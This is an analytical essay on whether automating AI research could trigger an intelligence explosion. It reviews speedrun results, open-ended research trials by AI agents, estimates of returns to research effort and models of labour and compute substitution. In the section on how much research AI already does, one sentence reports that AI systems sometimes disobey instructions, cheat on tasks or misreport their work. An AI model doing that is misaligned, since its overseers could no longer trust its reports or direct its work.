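*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve's discoveries cut the time needed to train a large language model by 1%. A large speedup to one operation can have a small effect on total training time. For example, if an operation takes 5% of the training time, making it 25% faster shortens training by only 1%.

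A 1% saving in training time is valuable to a company with enormous training costs, but halving the time would take about 69 such savings. Still, AlphaEvolve made this gain in a program that a leading company was already using, so it is better evidence about a laboratory with fixed chips than a much larger gain on a small test.

### Faster code and better ways to learn

The time a training run takes depends on how much arithmetic it needs and how fast the chips do it:

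time = C / (P × u)

C is the number of FLOP in the training run, P is the chips' top speed in FLOP per second, and u is the fraction of that speed that the program achieves. Writing faster code raises u, and finding a better learning method lowers C.

Better code can speed up training only until u, the fraction of the chips' top speed that a program uses, reaches 1. Perfect code could make a program that uses 1% of that speed 100 times as fast, but one that already uses 40% at most 2.5 times as fast. Engineers can also raise P, the top speed itself, by using less precise arithmetic, but they can't keep reducing precision without harming the model.

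According to BestHub, Recursive's record closed 18% of the gap between the human record and the hardware's limit, which would put the limit at about 67 seconds. But a training method that needs less arithmetic also lowers the minimum time. If a method needed half as much, it could finish in well under 67 seconds.

GPT-2 has become faster to train because training it takes less arithmetic and because the same chips now do that arithmetic faster. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training has become 707 times as fast on the same hardware since 2019. The FLOP needed fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or roughly 27 to 41 over seven years. The remaining factor of about 20 came from doing the arithmetic faster, and a laboratory whose code is already fast can't repeat most of that speedup.

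Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make the code run as fast as possible. The code runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, and the new version must pass checks that it still works correctly. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

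Suppose the original code takes 52 minutes. Opus 4 would cut this to about 17 minutes, the skilled person to 13 and Mythos Preview to one. These are the company's own figures, and they show a large improvement at a real engineering job in less than a year. But Mythos Preview isn't necessarily 13 times as good as the person, who might speed up the code much more with another week.

The result also depends on how much time the original code wasted. A 52-fold gain is possible only if the code is far slower than it could be, and Anthropic's engineers are unlikely to leave that much waste in the program that trains their largest models. If that program already used 40% of its chips' top speed, even a perfect programmer could make the same calculation run only 2.5 times as fast. For a larger gain, Mythos Preview would have to find a better training method.

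### Research without an automatic score

In a speedrun, an agent knows what to improve and gets a clear result after each attempt. Much research is less orderly, and researchers have to decide which ideas are worth testing, what evidence would be convincing and when to start again.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with two papers that were not yet public. They gave an agent the main question from each paper, without its methods or findings, and later asked the original authors to grade the agent's work. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data falls outside what a model for analysing tables can handle.

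The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate allowance of chips for experiments. They did all the engineering, read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty machines and produced two finished papers. But the original authors rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents started with reasonable ideas, some close to the authors' own, but tested them badly. In the study of personalities, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other study, the agent tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data and concluded that no such method would work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". Neither agent used even half of its budget for running the model, so more of the same resources probably wouldn't have helped.

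Other AI programs reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later pointed out. The agents mostly responded by adding warnings to their claims instead of changing the research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* suggests that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better researchers, just as answer-checking programs helped train reasoning models. But the reviews of the agents' drafts were almost all negative, and both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewers recognise good work.

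Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions. The newest models might do better. Opus 4.8 closed only 39% of the gap in Prime Intellect's contest, less than half as much as Fable 5, though skill at a speedrun may not carry over to choosing good research questions.

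Other AI-written papers have done better with reviewers who didn't know AI had written them. In 2025, a system called AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers that were submitted to a workshop at a major AI conference, and one scored well enough for acceptance. But workshops have lower standards than the main conference, and conference reviews are unreliable. When the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had two committees judge the same papers, they found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

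How much these failures would slow an AI laboratory is uncertain. METR classified each speedrun record by how original its idea was. The less original ideas together made training 21 times as fast, and the more original ones contributed a further factor of only about 1.5. If AI development is similar, agents could make a great deal of progress through careful testing alone.

But an idea that was easy to use may have been hard to invent. One contestant cut the record by 30% mostly by switching to FlexAttention, new software that other people had spent a long time building. Over a longer period, the transformer also contributed far more than all the small changes to it. A laboratory of AI agents could borrow such ideas while people kept inventing them, but an intelligence explosion would soon use up the ideas people had already published.

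### Does an improved system make the next improvement?

The speedrun can't show whether faster training would produce better agents that could then speed up training further. The contest's model has 124 million weights and is far too weak to replace the agent, however fast the agent trains it.

AlphaEvolve comes closer because it helped speed up the training of the Gemini models it runs on. But training the same model in 1% less time doesn't make it better at research. The saved compute could go towards training a slightly better model, but the published result doesn't show that the better model then found a larger saving.

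The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) does repeat the process. Kirgis and colleagues describe it as a growing collection of coding agents that change their own code. The system tests each new agent on programming tasks and keeps those that do well, which can then produce further agents. However, the language model inside the agents and some parts of the search stay the same. The agents can make better use of that model's abilities, much as a better harness did for GPT-6 Astra, but they don't train a more capable model.

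OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Luna then did slightly worse than Sol in Prime Intellect's contest, needing 3,110 steps to Sol's 3,042. A smaller model can still be useful to a laboratory with fixed chips, but this isn't a case of a system building a better researcher than itself.

AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that develop them, so earlier models already help build each new one. People still direct that work and the companies keep adding chips, so it is hard to tell how much of a new model's improvement came from the previous model. Anthropic says AI cannot yet design its own successor without help. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automating research have not reached the level needed for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

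There appears to be no published case in which an AI system trained a better AI researcher, which then made a larger improvement with the same compute. A laboratory could test for this by giving successive models the same chips and number of days to improve the laboratory's training method. It would train each new model with the method the previous one found, and count the compute used in every experiment. If each model improved the method by a larger factor than the last, each gain would be helping to produce a larger one.

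## An automated laboratory: can progress outrun diminishing returns?

Suppose a laboratory hands all its research to AI systems that run on the chips it already owns. When these systems make their software more efficient, the same chips can run more of them, so more AI researchers can look for the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, and each later one takes more work. Progress therefore accelerates only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the amount of work each new improvement takes.

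A real laboratory would also need chips for experiments and time to train new models. Leaving both aside for now makes it easier to see the effect of diminishing returns alone.

### A growing workforce and harder problems

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine a laboratory that measures its progress in research papers. It starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers.

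Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. Two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write 18. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows down. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

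Economists use an equation for the same problem:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of the software, R is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which A grows. The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to add researchers who work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

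The condition for acceleration follows in four steps:

1. On fixed chips, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, so R = kA, where k is a constant.
2. Putting this into the equation gives dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), where c combines the constants.
3. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, c · A^(λ−β).
4. This rate rises as A rises if λ is greater than β.

Researchers usually write the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. If r is exactly 1, efficiency doubles at a steady rate.

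Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Two hypothetical laboratories both have β = 0.5 and need six months for their first doubling. In the first, λ is 0.75, so r is 1.5 and each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last. In the second, λ is 0.4, so r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.07 times as long.

| Doublings | Total gain in efficiency | Time if r = 1.5 | Time if r = 0.8 |
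|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4 times | 11 months | 12 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 22 months | 35 months |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 31 months | 84 months |

At a steady pace, ten doublings would take 60 months. The two laboratories are only about a month apart after two doublings, so it would be hard to tell early on which path a newly automated laboratory was following.

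Progress can be fast even as it slows. Eth and Davidson consider a laboratory where software efficiency first doubles in one month and r is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet the software becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet automated a whole laboratory, so researchers estimate r from laboratories staffed by people. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, R^λ must have grown exactly as fast as A^β, because otherwise efficiency's growth rate would have changed. Therefore, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, r is 2.

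Eth and Davidson apply this to algorithms in general. For problems with a lot of data, the typical family of algorithms became about 28% more efficient each year over several decades. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. They say to take this figure with "an especially large grain of salt", since most programmers don't work on new algorithms.

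The evidence is better for particular fields. Epoch AI estimated an r of 1.4 for image recognition, using the number of researchers as its measure of effort. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a common method of planning), 1.6 for learning from trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill counted paper authors in three areas of AI research. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues. Only one of their three ranges lies entirely above 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

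| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Epoch AI | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

As with chess programs, these figures depend on which people researchers count. Leaving out a faster-growing field that supplied useful ideas makes the estimate of r too high, and including a fast-growing group that contributes little makes it too low.

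Some of the gains may also have come from growing computing power, in which case r would be lower for a laboratory with no new chips. But most estimates measure only how efficiently developers train a model, and leave out later improvements such as reasoning training and better harnesses. Including those improvements would make r higher.

### Adjusting r for a laboratory with fixed chips

Eth and Davidson tried to correct for these problems. They thought improvements made after the main training run might double r, and that counting more capable systems as well as cheaper ones might double it again. Their best guess was then 1 to 4 while hardware keeps growing, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware.

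*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, makes the adjustments one at a time, beginning with Epoch AI's figure for image recognition:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Add the value of more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Allow for no growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
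| Allow for no move to larger training runs | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy improvements used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

Some of these steps are based on data. For example, OpenAI measured the efficiency of image recognition at a fixed level of performance and found that it doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI's method gave a doubling time of nine months. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply r by 9/16 to remove gains that depended on larger runs. Other steps are closer to guesses. To value capability, they settle on a factor of 2, based on small machine-learning experiments that suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5.

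Without the two upward steps, the downward steps would bring r to about 0.4, far too low for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden consider values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible and put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%.

Their r also accounts for experiments. They credit half of software progress to researchers' thinking and half to compute for experiments, so they multiply λ by 0.5 before dividing by β. With their middle values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, this lowers r from 2.4 to 1.2.

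### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion rests partly on diminishing returns. Good ideas have become harder to find in many fields, including farming and drug development, and he sees no reason to expect AI research to be different. If each improvement takes more work than the last, growth may slow even while machines keep improving.

Computer chips are the best-known example of diminishing returns in research. For decades, engineers have regularly doubled the number of transistors on a chip. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

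An 18-fold rise in research effort is a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 20 times over the same period, so r for chips was roughly 5. Eth and Davidson report similar figures, about 5 for AI chips and 7 for computing hardware in general, though they think these may be too high. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find without r falling below 1. The chip industry had to hire its extra researchers, but in an automated laboratory better software would supply them.

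The chip figures still don't apply directly to AI software, because the 5 and the 7 are based on total spending, which pays for equipment as well as researchers. An automated laboratory with a fixed supply of chips can add only researchers. Davidson and Houlden also accept that returns diminish faster in most fields than they have in software so far, and that software may become more like those fields.

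The equation may fail for a very large workforce. As Chan and colleagues point out, economists have tested it on research that grew by a few per cent a year, and an explosion would need far faster growth. Taken literally, the equation implies that an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress instantly, but some problems can't be solved until others have been, however many researchers are available.

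Thorstad asked defenders of an intelligence explosion to support their assumptions about growth. They have since offered estimates, but most of the ranges include values above and below 1, the threshold for an explosion. These estimates counter the claim that diminishing returns make an explosion impossible, but they leave open whether one would happen.

### How large an explosion might be

Davidson and Houlden used their estimate of r to forecast how much progress would follow once AI systems could do all of a laboratory's research. They assumed that 30 AI systems would replace each human researcher and that each system would think 30 times as fast as a human, so the laboratory would have 900 times as much research labour. They simulated progress with no new chips and no pauses for safety checks.

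| Progress at recent rates | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

The forecast compares software progress after automation with all recent AI progress, including gains from extra chips. Three years of that overall progress separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models. Davidson and Houlden credit half of recent progress to software, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software progress at the recent rate.

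Much of this forecast depends on how much the pace jumps when AI systems start doing the research, before any feedback. Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to become about eight times as fast at that point, with a range of 2 to 32. They drew partly on a survey of five human AI researchers, whose estimates for overall AI progress ran from 2 to 20 times. If an eightfold pace held for a year without accelerating, the laboratory would make eight years of software progress at the recent rate, or four years of overall AI progress, which is already more than three.

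In their middle case, progress accelerates only slightly, with the second doubling taking about 97% as long as the first. They also assume that r falls steadily as software approaches the limit of what the chips can do. If r starts at 1.2 and reaches zero at the limit, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance. On their middle estimate of that distance, progress would start to slow after a roughly 70-fold gain, but would still be much faster than today's.

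According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are sceptical that an explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. In the earlier example with r = 1.5, a tenfold gain would take nearly a year and a half, and by then progress would be only 1.8 times as fast as at the start. Acceleration that ended there would barely count as an explosion, unless it followed a large initial jump.

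Davidson and Houlden expect the gains to continue for at least several factors of ten. The two sides disagree about when the easy improvements will run out. Past data can't show when that will happen, because nobody has seen software improve under such a large research workforce.

Chan and colleagues calculate the effect of acceleration without an initial jump. Ho and Whitfill's average values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes more than ten times as fast after nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total. A year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

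This result depends on an unusually high value of λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while most such models assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate work. If r stays the same but λ is 0.6, as in Davidson and Houlden's middle case, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and progress takes about 37 months to become ten times as fast. Progress still accelerates because the ratio of λ to β is unchanged, but it does so more slowly because the difference between them is smaller.

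### Acceleration without infinity

If r stays above 1, the equation implies that efficiency becomes infinite at a definite date. With r = 1.5 and a first doubling of six months, this would happen after about 38 months. Toby Ord, in his analysis for Forethought, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. But the result still matters, because the assumption that produces it also affects the rest of the forecast.

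In the equation, every small improvement immediately helps with the next one. In practice, a laboratory has to finish a better system before using it. Ord calls the time for one round of this process the generation time.

Suppose that each round of improvement takes three months and adds the square of the current level. A system at level 1 reaches level 2 after three months, 6 after six months, 42 after nine and 1,806 after a year. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the level is finite at every date. If the same improvement happened continuously, the level would become infinite in three months.

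For infinite growth in a limited time, the time each round takes has to shrink towards zero. It also has to shrink fast enough. If the rounds take 1 month, then ½, then ¼ and so on, infinitely many fit into two months. But if they take 1 month, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time grows without limit, so only finitely many finish by any given date.

Ord concludes that a process made of separate rounds normally grows faster than exponentially, but without becoming infinite in a finite time. Because training a new leading model takes about three months, forecasts that treat improvement as continuous can greatly exaggerate progress in the first few rounds. Such forecasts are more realistic for changes that take effect within hours, such as a better harness.

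### Alec Radford and the freshmen

The standard equation treats research effort as a single total. Doubling the number of researchers has the same effect as making each one twice as good, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI points out that if this were right, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

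Tadepalli finds this implausible. A thousand students could run more tests than one person, but if the hard part is choosing which idea to pursue, and none of them can do that well, another thousand will add very little. An automated laboratory that ran a thousand times as many copies of one AI researcher would have the same problem.

His model therefore divides research into many tasks. AI systems can do some share of them, which he calls α, and people have to do the rest. The tasks complement each other, so neglecting one holds back the whole. How much it does so depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which he sets at 0.61. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research output can't exceed

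L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is what the human researchers could produce alone. If AI can do half the tasks, this ceiling is about six times human output. At 90% it is about 370 times, and at 99% about 130,000 times. More efficient software brings the laboratory closer to the ceiling, but only AI that can do new tasks raises it.

A second limit is the size of the workforce. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and its chips can run the equivalent of 10,000 more. Even if AI systems learn to do nearly every task, total effort can't exceed that of 11,000 researchers until the software becomes more efficient.

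An explosion on fixed chips therefore requires two things. When research effort to date doubles, the number of AI researchers the chips can run must more than double, and so must the ceiling set by the tasks that only people can do. Tadepalli calls the number of times the first doubles the efficiency returns, and the number of times the second doubles the capability returns. Both must be above 1, and a high value of one can't make up for a low value of the other.

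### Measuring both returns

Tadepalli calculates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of AI's efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. He estimates that the compute needed for a given task falls about 2.5-fold a year, and that research staff at leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold a year. The formula uses logarithmic rates, which are 0.92 and 0.86, so the efficiency returns are 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

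Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person needs. He reasons as follows:

1. Since 2023, the time horizon of leading systems has doubled every 131 days.
2. About 46% of that growth came from better software, and the rest from more compute.
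3. Judging by how long METR's tasks take people, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
4. The tasks left to people hold back everything else, so reducing them raises the ceiling on research output quickly.

If people still had to do half of all research, one doubling of the horizon would cut their share to 20%, and a second would cut it to 8%. Dividing the growth of the ceiling by the growth of research staff gives capability returns of 3.45.

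Every input is uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| Condition | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns above 1 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns above 1 | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | – | – | 49% |

An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency would be the bottleneck, because efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

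Even so, the estimate of 1.07 is fragile. Tadepalli averaged four rates of efficiency progress, and the choice of rate makes a large difference:

| Measure of efficiency progress | Yearly gain | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Falling compute to run language models | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Falling compute to train language models | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Falling compute to train image-recognition models | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
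| Only training improvements that don't depend on scale | 1.1 times | 0.10 |

The rate for running models is closest to the one the model requires, but it covers only a short period. The lowest rate matters because a laboratory that can't enlarge its training runs might lose the gains that depend on larger runs.

The measure of research effort matters just as much. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading laboratories, but research and engineering staff across the industry grew by only about 23% a year. With that figure, the efficiency returns would be about 4.4. If growth in compute for experiments also counted as research effort, the returns would be about 0.8. People outside the leading laboratories contribute some useful ideas, so neither extreme is obviously wrong.

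The capability estimate has a different weakness, because it assumes that an AI system can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, but the agents that tried to answer open research questions failed because of poor judgement. If AI systems learn to do long tasks without learning which research is worth doing, the time horizon will rise faster than the share of research they can handle.

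The evidence on long tasks is also limited. Tadepalli's estimate of how work divides among tasks of different lengths rests on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks longer than an hour would lower the capability returns to about 1.4, which is still above 1 but leaves much less room for error in the other inputs.

The model only partly solves the problem of Radford and the freshmen. Within each task, better work and more work are still interchangeable. An AI system that chose research directions much better than any person would count as a more efficient worker at that task, so the model can't represent an explosion driven by exceptional judgement. The model also never reaches full automation. If people had no tasks left, they couldn't slow the AI researchers, and the efficiency condition would matter most.

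Tadepalli suggests that governments wanting to prevent an explosion should try to slow efficiency progress, since it is probably the bottleneck. At his central estimate, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough. But the estimate ranges from 0.45 to 2.52, so a regulator couldn't know whether 6% was far too little or no reduction was needed.

### How much research AI systems already do

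Automation has moved quickly at the companies that build AI. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Google said its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code, and OpenAI said its staff use AI in practically every part of the company.

Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also built a broader index. Its staff listed 378 kinds of research and development work, weighted each by the time people spend on it, and rated how far AI had automated each one. The share of this work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic published the totals but not the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check which kinds of work remain.

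Suppose AI instantly did 26% of the work, as in the index, and staff spent the time they saved on everything else. If research needed every kind of work in fixed proportions, it would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast, a 35% speedup rather than 26%. With Tadepalli's formula, in which extra work on one task can partly make up for less on another, it would go at most about 2.2 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%.

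By the same calculation, the later stages of automation matter more. The possible speed-up was at most 3% when the index was at 1%, but it would be between 10 and 370 times at 90%. A steady rise in the index could therefore bring small gains for a long time and then very large ones, if the laboratory had enough chips to run all the AI researchers it needed.

According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, so people have to check their work. But the best systems can now complete research tasks that take an expert hours or days, up from only seconds in 2023. If the recent trend continues, by mid-2028 they could complete projects that take people several months, though Chan and colleagues call such projections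 tentative.

They think AI research may be easier to automate than most work. Researchers do nearly all of it on computers, many results have clear measures of success, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. A company that succeeded would also gain a large advantage over its competitors.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets a stricter test than measuring the share of work that AI does. Progress must keep accelerating even if outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stop growing. Chan and colleagues judge that gains so far fall short, but they still consider an explosion plausible enough that governments should prepare urgently. Chan's co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two companies that are trying to automate their own research.

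The companies hold much of the evidence that could narrow the estimates of r. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring the companies to report how much of their research is done by AI systems and how quickly their software becomes more efficient. They also want to know how each company divides its research spending among people, chips that run AI researchers, and chips that run experiments.

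## The same laboratory with no new chips: how far experiments hold it back

An automated laboratory could generate many ideas for improving its models without knowing which of them work. Researchers can seldom predict whether a change to a training method will help, so they train one model with the change and another without it, and compare the two. Every comparison requires chips, which forecasts of an intelligence explosion often leave out. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, Tadepalli names experiments as a possible bottleneck but leaves them to future research. If a laboratory can't buy more chips, its progress depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

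### When labour grows and compute doesn't

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for research that needs both labour and compute is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is the pace of progress, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour. All three equal 1 at the start. The formula weights labour and compute equally, so at first a 1% increase in either raises Y by the same amount. If σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(K × L).

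Suppose AI researchers increase the laboratory's labour a thousandfold while its compute for experiments stays the same.

| σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Highest pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2 | 266 times | No limit |

When σ is 0, labour can't replace compute at all, just as extra drivers are no use to a delivery company without extra vans. A σ of 0.5 fits a project in which researchers spend half the time thinking and half waiting for experiments. Even if the thinking became instant, the waiting would remain, so the project could go at most twice as fast. When σ is 1, there is no limit to how fast progress can go, but labour has to grow 100-fold to make it ten times as fast.

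These figures leave out the chips needed to run the extra AI researchers. If the laboratory used half its experiment chips to run them, the pace at σ = 1 would rise 22-fold instead of 32-fold. At σ = 0.5 the whole gain would disappear, and at σ = 0 progress would be half as fast as before.

Whitfill and Wu worked out the conditions for an explosion, which depend on σ. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to be above 1, so with equal weights r has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, the extra labour eventually stops helping, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could cause one without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

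A σ slightly below 1 might not matter for a long time, however. At 0.91, the ceiling is about 1,000 times the original pace.

### Four laboratories and two answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how laboratories had divided their money between people and chips. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Over those years, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will respond by using more compute per person, if compute can do some of the work of people. If it can't, the laboratory will keep roughly the same mix whatever the prices. In symbols,

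ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + a constant

where H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. So σ is the slope of a line through the data. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a laboratory with a σ of 2.58 uses 2^2.58, or about six times, as much compute per person. A laboratory with a σ of 0 changes nothing.

Whitfill and Wu's baseline model gives a σ of 2.58. As compute got cheaper, the laboratories used far more of it per person, which suggests that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

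Their other model, the frontier-experiments model, counts experiments instead of FLOP. As a laboratory's main training run grows, an experiment may have to grow with it to show anything useful about it. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while the main run becomes 100 times as large. An experiment at 1% of the main run's scale then costs ten times as much as before. Whitfill and Wu found that the cost of such experiments had risen faster than wages, yet laboratories kept paying for them, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them. The model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the theory, but the margin of error easily includes zero.

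The models use the same data and differ only in whether useful experiments have to grow with the main run. Whitfill and Wu could not settle this from the data, partly because they had no yearly figures for experiment compute. They assumed experiment compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments in advance for every laboratory and year. Once the model allows for training compute, its estimate of σ depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be "badly wrong".

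A third may be far too low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, nine times as much as the final training runs. The size of the ratio wouldn't affect σ if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with parts of the data and with other measures of prices:

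| Version | Observations | σ, baseline model | σ, frontier-experiments model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call these results similar, but the baseline estimate falls below the critical value of 1 when they calculate compute prices differently. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out a σ of 1.

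Each observation is one laboratory in one year, and consecutive years at the same company are much alike. Anything else that changed steadily over the decade could produce the same slope. For example, laboratories learned that larger models work better and bought more chips for that reason, which the baseline model would wrongly count as a response to prices. The staff counts also include people who do no research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. There is too little data to show whether σ is above or below 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu later co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive.

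The study shows that what matters most is whether experiments need proportionally more compute as the main runs grow. Chan and colleagues conclude from the study that software alone could not cause an explosion if this is the case, but they consider it unclear whether it is.

### Cutting the returns to a third

Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill worked through the intermediate case, in which σ is 1 and the result depends on the weights given to labor and compute. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on each input shows how much its research depends on that input. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, so compute made up 59% of the total. Compute's share rose to about 75% when Ho and Whitfill left out staff who do no research and added pay in shares and other research spending, and they settled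 on two-thirds as their estimate.

When labour has a weight of one-third, doubling it alone multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), or 1.26. A laboratory with no new chips therefore gets a third of the usual returns. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, based on counts of paper authors, then fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6.

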